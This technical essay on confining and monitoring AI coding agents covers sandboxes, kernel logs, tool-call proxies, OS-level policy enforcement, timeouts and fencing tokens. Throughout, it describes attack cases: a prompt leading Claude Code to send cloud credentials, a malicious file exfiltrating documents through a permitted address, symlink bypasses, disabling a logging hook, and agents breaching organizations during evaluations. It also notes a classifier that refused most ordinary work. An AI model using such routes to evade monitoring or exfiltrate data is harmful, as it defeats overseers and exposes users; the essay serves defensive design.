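| Requirement for the agent's processes | What `build_docs.sh` could do otherwise |
|---|---|
| They run with fewer rights than the executor and the kernel | Stop the kernel or change the executor's settings |
| They have no credentials that bypass a sink's check | Publish to the repository with the owner's key |
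| They can reach only the files and network addresses the task needs | Change `deploy.yaml` or upload a customer's file |
| They can't reach the log, the signing keys or the harness's settings | Rewrite an entry, sign a permit or turn off the recording |
| They have limits on memory, disk space and the number of processes | Fill the disk, so that the kernel can't add entries |

PunkGo's energy budget doesn't replace the resource limits in the last row, because the kernel deducts energy only for actions reported to it. A time limit is also necessary, but it raises the separate question of who stops the process.

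In a February 2026 test, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine instructions but included a step to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. The model's defences look for departures from the user's wishes, so they had little to detect when the instruction came from the user. Limits on files and network traffic would have blocked the transfer regardless of how the model interpreted the prompt. In Cowork, credentials stay outside the virtual machine, which gets a restricted token for each session.

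Permission to contact a network address is in effect permission to use everything it offers, so even a short list of permitted addresses can allow too much. Cowork's virtual machine has to contact Anthropic's service, so that address was on its list. An outside report then described how a malicious file could make the agent upload the user's documents to an attacker's account at the same service. The upload went through because the address was permitted. Anthropic now checks that each request carries the virtual machine's own session token.

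Checks on file names can fail in a similar way. A symbolic link is an entry in a folder that points to a file somewhere else. The build script could create a link called `workspace/docs/settings.md` that points to `workspace/config/deploy.yaml`, then write to the link. A check of the name alone would allow the write. The executor has to find the link's target before it compares the path with the rule.

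The harness's settings need protection because PunkGo learns what the agent did through Claude Code's hooks, which can be defined in a settings file inside the project folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in which Claude Code acted on a project's contents before the user had agreed to trust the folder. In the simplest case, a hook from a downloaded project ran at start-up. A script that can edit the settings could also remove PunkGo's hook. The log would still pass every integrity check, but it would have no entries for the agent's later actions.

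An operator given these duties may still carry them out incorrectly. In July 2026, Anadolu Agency reported that AI models had breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations.

### Containers, filters and virtual machines

Executors can choose among several kinds of isolation, which differ mainly in how much they share with the host computer:

| Method | What it separates | What it shares with the host |
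|---|---|---|
| Container | The processes' view of files, other processes and the network | The operating system's kernel |
| System-call filter | Permitted requests to the operating system from forbidden ones | The operating system's kernel, and everything the permitted requests can reach |
| MicroVM | A whole small computer, with its own operating-system kernel | The hardware and the hypervisor, the software that divides it up |

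A container is quick to start, but a flaw in the kernel it shares with the host can let a process escape. gVisor reduces this risk by putting another program between the container and the host. That program handles most system calls itself, so fewer reach the host's kernel. Anthropic uses gVisor for code that its claude.ai chat service runs on the company's servers, where each session has its own temporary files.

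System-call filters can limit the requests a process makes to the shared kernel. For example, Linux's basic filter, seccomp, can prevent a process from starting other programs. But seccomp can check only the type of request and some numbers, not the text of a file path, so it can't distinguish a write to `workspace/docs/index.md` from a write to `deploy.yaml`. That requires Landlock or a separate program that looks up the path. If a separate program does the check, the agent's process mustn't be able to change the path between the check and the write.

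In a microVM, a process that takes control of the kernel is still inside the virtual machine. To get out, it has to exploit a flaw in the hypervisor or the hardware, or use a connection that the operator left open.

None of these methods protects `deploy.yaml` if the executor makes the whole workspace writable. As Anthropic described it in May 2026, Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files and write inside the workspace, and blocks the network by default. `deploy.yaml` is inside the workspace, so the build script could change it without leaving the sandbox. Cowork's virtual machine has the same limit, because the agent can damage anything in a folder the user has shared with write access.

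The executor in the running example would have to make the workspace read-only except under `docs`. Cowork's shared folders can already be read-only, writable, or writable without deletion.

Even a coarse sandbox has advantages over asking a person for permission each time. Claude Code's users approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention as the requests added up. Claude Code's sandbox reduced the number of requests by 84%.

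Strong isolation also makes monitoring harder. Companies found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, which looked like a single process from outside. An operating-system trace for comparison with PunkGo's log would face the same problem. The tracing program would have to run inside the virtual machine, where an agent that gained control of the kernel could switch it off. Administrators can collect Cowork's event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring.

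### Checking only the tool calls

A proxy in front of the agent's tools is easier to install than any of these. Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, presents a proxy called ARM and claims that it meets Anderson's three requirements: every tool call goes through the proxy, the proxy runs in a separate process that the agent can't modify, and its checks follow fixed rules in about 910 lines of Python. Chinaei concedes that the code can't guarantee the first requirement by itself, because the operator has to route all the calls through the proxy.

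Correct routing still wouldn't protect `deploy.yaml`. ARM checks a call's arguments for forbidden paths, such as the folder holding a user's login keys. The request to run `build_docs.sh` contains no forbidden paths, and the script's write to `deploy.yaml` isn't a tool call, so ARM never receives it.

The tool layer has information that the operating system lacks. In Chinaei's main example, an attacker's text leads an agent to request a protected password file. ARM refuses, but the reason for the refusal reveals that the file exists, and the agent tries to email this fact to the attacker. The email contains no data from the file, so a check that only tracks data would allow it. ARM records the refusal, links it to the agent's next call and blocks the email.

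Chinaei tested ARM on three attacks built by hand, each designed around one feature that a simpler version lacked. ARM blocked all three and the simpler version blocked none. Each decision took less than a millisecond. These tests show that the features work as intended, but they don't measure how often ARM would block legitimate work. Such blocking could be a serious problem, because ARM links every refusal to the next call, whatever that call is. Read literally, the rule would refuse the next call, treat that as a new refusal and then refuse the one after it, so one forbidden request could stop an agent for the rest of its session.

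### Checking in the operating system

ActPlane and *AgentBouncer* put the check below the tools, so it also applies to a script's own actions. ActPlane uses eBPF and follows all of the agent's descendant processes, so the same rules apply to a script the agent starts and to any program that script starts. A `block` rule prevents an operation, while a `kill` rule ends the process just after the operation happens, so only `block` would be good enough for `deploy.yaml`.

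Zheng and colleagues took 38 rules, such as "run tests before committing", from the instruction files that real software projects give to coding agents. For each rule they prepared two sequences of actions that obeyed it and three that broke it. The violations happened in a direct tool call, in a script, or behind a command that looked harmless. A language model then judged whether each case ended well, which for a violation meant the agent went back to following the rule.

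| System | Cases that ended well, out of 190 |
|---|---|
| Language model judging each tool call | 48.4% |
| Text patterns on tool calls | 45.3% |
| Data tracking at the tool layer | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without explanations | 53.7% |
| ActPlane | 75.8% |

The three tool-layer systems did about as well as ActPlane on direct violations but caught almost none of those hidden behind harmless-looking commands, which strongly supports checking in the operating system. However, much of ActPlane's lead in the table comes from its explanations. Both versions of ActPlane, shown in the last two rows, detected about three-quarters of the violations, but agents that received only a bare refusal seldom corrected themselves, while those told which rule they had broken and how to comply nearly always did.

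In a separate test of 361 workplace tasks, unrestrained agents did something unsafe in 106. ActPlane stopped 78 of these. It missed harmful messages, harmful file contents and changes inside other services, which its checks on files and processes didn't cover. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. ActPlane slowed a replay of agent work by 1.9% and a large software build by up to 8.4%.

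The operator's rules go through a compiler, as the agent's do, so a compiler bug could leave `deploy.yaml` unprotected. Zheng and colleagues leave the compiler that translates the rules out of their trusted computing base, arguing that a bug in it could weaken only the agent's own rules. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) describes a compiler for a similar purpose that uses Basin and colleagues' distinction between controllable and observable events to reject any rule the operating system can't enforce.

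*AgentBouncer* also divides the actor as the running example requires, with the tools running in a container and the monitor and harness outside it. Its developers tested it with 85 malicious goals, each delivered in four ways. In one case, the agent made an innocent-looking call to a tool named `validate_patch`. The tool checked the agent's patch, as described, but also tried to delete a system file that held password data. *AgentBouncer* blocked the deletion, and the agent finished its task.

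| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks solved when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 71.5% |
| Fixed rules on tool calls | 28.8% | 63.5% |
| Comparison of tool calls with a plan | 83.5% | 67.1% |
| Safety classifier on tool calls | 11.5% | 1.2% |
| Monitor that reacts after events | 33.8% | 76.5% |
| *AgentBouncer* | 10.6% | 72.9% |

The safety classifier stopped nearly as many attacks as *AgentBouncer*, but only because it refused most of what the agent tried to do. The monitor that reacted to events after they happened killed the malicious process, but in 24 attacks the full damage was already done. A committer-style kernel receives its reports even later than that monitor did.

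*AgentBouncer* increased the average task time from 60 to 108 seconds. Its language model decided only about 8 of the roughly 28,000 access requests in a typical task, and fixed rules and stored decisions covered the rest. With the fixed rules alone, no attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 8.2% of its tasks because the rules didn't allow it to edit the project's files.

The documentation agent has an easier job than the agents in that test because its owner knows in advance where it may write. A fixed rule that allows writes under `workspace/docs` and refuses all others would let the agent work without calling a language model to check each write. *AgentBouncer* accepts such rules from the operator. The language model is more useful for open-ended tasks, but it sometimes lacks the information to judge them. In 5 of 20 attempts, an attacker planted commands in a file that runs whenever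 the user opens a terminal, because the model received the name of the file to be changed but not the new text.

### When a proof depends on confinement

Confinement matters even for a system that demands a mathematical proof before every action. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) propose that an agent attach to each tool call a proof that the call respects a formal contract. A sandbox called the Airlock (unrelated to Abdollahi and colleagues' system of the same name) checks the proof and makes the call only if the proof is correct. The guarantee covers every agent, including a malicious one, provided that the agent runs inside the Airlock and can reach the outside world only through the contract's tools. The Airlock also holds whatever the contract places in its custody, such as money or documents.

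In their main example, a travel agency's agent arranges a family's trip and a visa. The contract allows the agent to send the passport only to the consulate. When an email contains a hidden instruction to send the passport to another address, the agent can't produce a valid proof, so nothing is sent. The agent never receives the passport's contents, and every tool that can send the passport records the recipient.

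If the agent instead had its own copy of the passport and an ordinary internet connection, it could send the passport to anyone without making a tool call. Every proof the Airlock had checked would still be correct, and the contract's records would list only the consulate. Zhang's boundary invariant, which covers only what enters the log, has the same weakness.

Ciliberto and colleagues let anyone host the Airlock, because both parties use a signed statement from the hardware to check which software is running before they sign. The parties also have to trust the descriptions of what each tool can do, since the proofs assume these are correct. If a tool runs `build_docs.sh`, a description saying it cannot write to `deploy.yaml` would be true only if a sandbox prevented such writes.

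## Who must stop an action that runs too long?

PunkGo's kernel won't stop an action that runs too long, because Zhang makes timeouts, like sandboxing, the actor's responsibility. A sandbox limits what `build_docs.sh` can reach, but the script might still wait forever for a web server that never responds, or write its pages an hour too late.

The word "timeout" covers three different limits, and each needs a different owner because a component can end only what it controls:

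| Time limit | Owner | What the owner does when time runs out | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long a request may wait for approval | Kernel | Turns the request into a rejection | A program that has already run |
| How long a program may run | Executor | Kills the program's processes | Requests the program has already sent |
| How long an authorization is valid | Sink | Refuses any request that arrives later | Effects it has already applied |

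### When nobody answers a request for approval

A held request exists only as a record in the kernel's database, so the kernel can end it on its own. In PunkGo, an envelope can set `hold_timeout_secs`, the number of seconds a request may wait. If nobody answers in time, the kernel treats the request as rejected and applies the usual 20% charge.

Without this setting, a request can wait indefinitely and keep its energy locked. In the earlier example, six unanswered `mutate` requests locked 90 of an agent's 100 units. A five-minute limit would release 72 of those units and leave the agent with 82 for other work.

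Each envelope has a single waiting-time setting, so correcting a page and publishing a website wait equally long unless the owner puts them in separate envelopes.

Treating silence as a refusal is the safe choice when approval comes before the effect, as it would with permits. In PunkGo's present design, the pages stay public whether someone rejects the request about `external/publish.sh` or never answers it.

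A component can do more at a deadline if it holds more of the assets involved. In the travel contract that Ciliberto and colleagues describe, the Airlock holds a €300 payment for the travel agency. If the agency hasn't finished 30 days after signing, the Airlock ends the contract and refunds the money without asking anyone. But it can't retrieve a passport that it has already sent to the consulate.

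### Why a log entry can't end a process

Suppose `build_docs.sh` may run for at most 60 seconds. A monitor can observe the clock but cannot stop it, so enforcing the limit means stopping the script before the time is up. The executor can do this by killing the script, but a component that only keeps records cannot.

PunkGo's kernel gets no signal to start a timer, because an `execute` report arrives only after the program has ended. If the program never ends, no report arrives, and the log looks the same as if the program had never started.

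The time limit on an envelope doesn't help either, and it can leave the record incomplete. PunkGo's code uses what it calls lazy expiry, where the kernel compares the envelope's end time with the clock only when something triggers the check. Suppose the agent starts the script in the ninth minute of a ten-minute envelope, and the script finishes in the eleventh. The envelope has expired by then, so the kernel rejects the report and the log omits the run. The harness could still record the run as an `observe`, which needs no envelope.

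A future version of the kernel could accept an intent entry when a program starts and add an "expired" entry when the program's time runs out. The "expired" entry would be useful to a reader or to an executor waiting for a signal, but it would not stop the program by itself.

### A write at second 75

Suppose the script has a 60-second limit but would not change `workspace/docs/index.md` until second 75. The table compares three cases. In the last one, the script sends the page to a remote publishing service instead of writing it itself.

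| Second | Kernel only marks expiry | Executor kills a local script | Executor kills a script that has sent a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The script starts | The script starts | The script starts |
| 58 | The script is still working | The script is still working | The script sends the page, and the service puts it in a queue |
| 60 | The kernel logs "expired" | The executor kills all the script's processes | The executor kills all the script's processes |
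| 75 | The script writes the page | Nothing happens | The service publishes the page |

In the first case, the log marks an action as expired 15 seconds before the action takes effect, so anyone who reads "expired" as "not done" will be wrong.

In the second case, the kill works only if it reaches every process. `build_docs.sh` probably starts other programs, such as a page generator. If the executor kills only the script, the generator can keep running and write the page at second 75. On Unix-like systems, the executor can put the script and its children in a process group and send a kill signal to the whole group.

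A program can leave its process group, however, so a script can start a child process in a new group that keeps running after the original group is killed. Running the script in a container or a virtual machine is safer, because the executor can shut down everything inside at once. This still doesn't stop work that the script has scheduled outside. If the script can reach the host's task scheduler, it can schedule a job for second 75 and then exit, so the sandbox has to block access to the scheduler in advance.

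Executors often signal a program to stop before they force it to, which gives it time to close its files. If the program gets ten seconds for this and the limit is 60 seconds, the executor has to send the signal after 50 seconds. A forced stop can leave only 20 of 40 pages rewritten. This does little harm if the script works on a copy of the workspace, because the harness can throw the copy away.

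The executor can't stop the action in the third case, because the request has already left the machine and killing its sender doesn't recall it. The harness can only send the service a cancellation request.

### Asking a remote service to stop

Many agents call remote tools through the Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, a standard for connecting harnesses to servers, which are programs that provide tools. By July 2026, developers were downloading its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month.

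The Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), part of the 28 July revision, states that a harness should set a time limit for every request, and should cancel the request and stop waiting when the time is up. If the server runs on the same machine and communicates through standard input and output, the harness cancels by sending a short message that names the request. Over HTTP, the harness closes the connection on which it was expecting the response, and the server must treat any disconnection as a cancellation. A laptop that briefly loses its network connection can therefore cancel a request by accident.

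The server should then stop working on the request, but the protocol doesn't require it to. It may ignore the cancellation message if it doesn't recognize the request, can't cancel it or has already finished it when the message arrives.

A server that follows the recommendations sends no response to a cancelled request, and the harness should ignore any response that arrives late. A harness that cancels at second 60 therefore normally can't determine from the protocol messages alone whether the publishing service stopped, finished or carried on.

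MCP also lets a harness restart its timer whenever the server reports progress. The harness should still enforce a maximum total wait, since a faulty server could report progress forever.

The Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes an optional extension for long jobs. The server immediately returns an identifier for the job, which the harness can use to check the status later, even after a crash. Here too, the server must acknowledge a request to cancel but does not have to stop the job.

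The Model Context Protocol's draft specification for tasks lets the harness delete its information about a job as soon as it requests cancellation. A harness that keeps an accurate log shouldn't do this, because the job may still finish, and the job's identifier is the simplest way to find out whether it did.

The status labels can also mislead. Any job can have a lifetime, after which the server may mark it `failed` and delete it, even if the job has already published the page. The label `completed` includes calls in which the tool itself returned an error.

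### How Temporal divides the work

Temporal, a system for running long jobs that must survive crashes, divides its work much as a committer-style kernel does. A central server keeps the history and the timers. Separate programs called workers carry out a job's steps, which Temporal calls activities.

Temporal's *Detecting Activity failures* explains the start-to-close timeout, one of the two timeouts that matter most here. It limits a single attempt at an activity. The server needs this limit because it receives nothing from a worker that has crashed or lost its connection, so it can't distinguish that worker from a slow one.

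Temporal recommends making this timeout longer than the longest time the activity could take. If an activity can take an hour, the server might not react to a crash in the second minute until the hour is over. A heartbeat timeout shortens this delay. The worker sends regular signals, called heartbeats, and the server treats the attempt as failed if the gap between them exceeds the timeout. With a heartbeat timeout of 30 seconds, the server would react to the crash within about half a minute.

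A heartbeat can also contain a progress note, such as "20 of 40 pages done", so the next attempt can continue from there. The note may be out of date because workers limit how often they send heartbeats. With a 30-second timeout, a worker may wait 24 seconds between heartbeats, so a crash can lose the last 24 seconds of progress.

When either timeout expires, the server records it and starts another attempt if the job's settings allow one. The server doesn't stop the code still running on the old worker. It rejects that worker's next heartbeat, but the activity ends only if its code responds to the rejection. An activity that sends no heartbeats can't receive a cancellation from the server.

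Most of Temporal's SDKs therefore add timers on the worker, where the activity's code runs. In the Python, TypeScript, .NET and Ruby SDKs, the worker cancels an activity about five seconds after either timeout expires. The cancellation is still a request that the activity's code has to act on.

Suppose a Python activity starts `build_docs.sh` with a start-to-close timeout of 60 seconds:

1. At second 60, the server records the timeout. It may start a second attempt on another machine.
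2. At about second 65, the first worker cancels its activity.
3. If the activity's code responds by killing the script and its children, nothing happens at second 75. If it doesn't, the script writes the page while the second attempt is building the same page.

The server discards any result the first attempt reports after the timeout. Its history then records the attempt as timed out, even though the attempt changed the page. This is reasonable for a system meant to get jobs done, but anyone using the history as a record of effects would miss the first write.

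Temporal also has a schedule-to-close timeout, which limits the total time for all attempts at an activity. Temporal recommends it for hard deadlines. When it expires, the server starts no more attempts, but an attempt that is already running continues and can still have effects after the deadline.

Temporal recommends giving calls to other services shorter time limits than the activity that makes them, which would help in the third case of the timeline. If the script's call to the publishing service started at second 20 with a limit of 20 seconds, it would time out at second 40. The executor would not kill the script until second 60, so the script would have 20 seconds to check with the service what had happened.

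### When a retry overlaps with the first attempt

The harness will often retry after a timeout, which creates a new problem. In the third case, the first attempt's request is still in the publishing service's queue when the executor kills the script at second 60. Suppose a second attempt starts at second 61 and, like the first, has permission to publish. It publishes a corrected page at second 70, but at second 75 the service processes the first request and replaces the corrected page with the uncorrected one.

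A lease, which is a right to act until a stated time, can prevent this if the service checks it at the moment of publishing. Suppose the first attempt's lease ends at second 60. A check by the script doesn't help, because the lease is still valid when the script sends the request at second 58. When the service checks the lease at second 75, it has expired, so the service refuses the request. CommitGate's expiring reservations work this way.

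Leases need a well-chosen length. If the lease had lasted five minutes, to allow for a slow network, the old request would still have been valid at second 75. A very short lease would cause needless refusals.

A fencing token solves the problem without a clock. It is a number attached to each attempt, and each new attempt gets a higher number than all earlier ones. For each target, the sink stores the highest token $h$ it has accepted so far. It accepts a request with token $n$ only if

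$$n \geq h$$

and then sets $h$ to $n$ in the same indivisible step as the effect. Suppose the last accepted token for the page is 6, and the two attempts have tokens 7 and 8:

| Second | Event | Highest token before | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | The service receives the first attempt's request, with token 7 | 6 | The request waits in the queue |
| 70 | The service processes the second attempt's request, with token 8 | 6 | Accepted, and the highest token becomes 8 |
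| 75 | The service processes the first attempt's request | 8 | Refused, because 7 is less than 8 |

A committer-style kernel is well suited to issuing fencing tokens. PunkGo's kernel already numbers its log entries in order, so the number of an attempt's intent entry could serve as the token for that attempt. The kernel would have to put the token in a signed permit, because an untrusted agent could otherwise invent a higher one.

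Santos-Grueiro uses a related method in a system where several agents share a job. A coordinator gives each worker and each branch of the job a version number, called an epoch. The sink checks these numbers in the same step that performs the effect, so it can refuse a write from a worker or branch that the coordinator has since replaced.

### Duplicates need a different number

Fencing tokens protect a newer result from an older request, but they don't prevent duplicates. If the service had processed the old request at second 65 and the new one at second 70, it would have accepted both. This is harmless for a page, because the corrected version comes last, but if the requests had been payments, both would have gone out.

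Besides a token that increases, a payment request should have an identifier that stays the same across attempts, so that the payment service can recognize a repeat and avoid paying twice. The request number in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) can't serve as this identifier, because MCP requires a new number when a harness repeats a tool call after supplying extra information that the server asked for. The harness therefore has to put the identifier in the arguments of the call, and the payment service has to look for it there.

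The harness could also check whether the first attempt succeeded before making a second one. The order of the steps matters. If the harness checks at second 62 and finds the old page, it may conclude that the first attempt failed, although the request is still in the queue. A safer procedure is to block the old attempt first:

1. The harness gets token 8 and asks the service to store it as the highest token, without changing the page.
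2. The service now refuses anything with a lower token, including the request in its queue.
3. The harness checks whether the page has changed. The first attempt can no longer alter the answer.
4. If the page hasn't changed, the harness makes the second attempt with token 8.

This requires a sink that stores tokens. If the sink doesn't store them, the owner can put a gateway in front of it to refuse old requests. The gateway can't stop a request that has already passed through it and is waiting at the sink.

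### What the log should contain after a timeout

"Expired" and "cancelled" describe what the harness or the kernel did about waiting. Neither word establishes what happened at the sink. Until somebody checks, the log should give the outcome as unknown. For the request that went out at second 58, a useful set of entries would be:

| Second | Entry | Who supplied the information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Intent to run `build_docs.sh`, with token 7 and a limit of 60 seconds | Harness |
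| 60 | Limit reached, all local processes killed, outcome unknown | Executor |
| 80 | Page published at second 75 | Publishing service |

The entry at second 60 stays in the log after the answer arrives. It shows that for 20 seconds nobody on the agent's side knew whether the page was public, which may explain what the agent did in that time. A harness can follow MCP's advice and ignore a late response when choosing its next step, but still send that response to the log.

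PunkGo's format can describe only part of what happens when an action runs too long. If the executor kills a local script, the harness can submit an `execute` report with the fingerprint of the partial output and an exit code. Many Unix shells give the code 137 after a forced kill, but the operating system also kills processes this way when memory runs out, so the code doesn't prove that a time limit was the reason. A remote request that times out has no exit code, and PunkGo defines no `execute` field for an unknown outcome.

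Whether the harness may retry before it knows the outcome depends on what a repetition would do:

| Action with an unknown outcome | Safe to retry? |
|---|---|
| Writing fixed contents to a page | Yes, if the sink refuses to overwrite a newer version |
| Paying through a service that recognizes repeated identifiers | Yes, with the same identifier |
| Adding a line to a file | Only after checking that the line isn't there |
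| Sending an email through a service that can't recognize repeats | Only after confirming that the first one didn't go out |

A harness may be unable to determine which row applies to an unfamiliar tool. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a tool's description can include a hint that repeating a call is safe. The default is that it isn't, and MCP requires harnesses to treat such hints as untrusted unless they trust the server that supplied them. A cautious harness would therefore treat an unfamiliar tool like the email service.

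Sometimes the check is impossible, for example because the mail provider doesn't list sent messages. The harness should then stop and ask a person, who can contact the recipient or decide whether two copies of the email would be worse than none.
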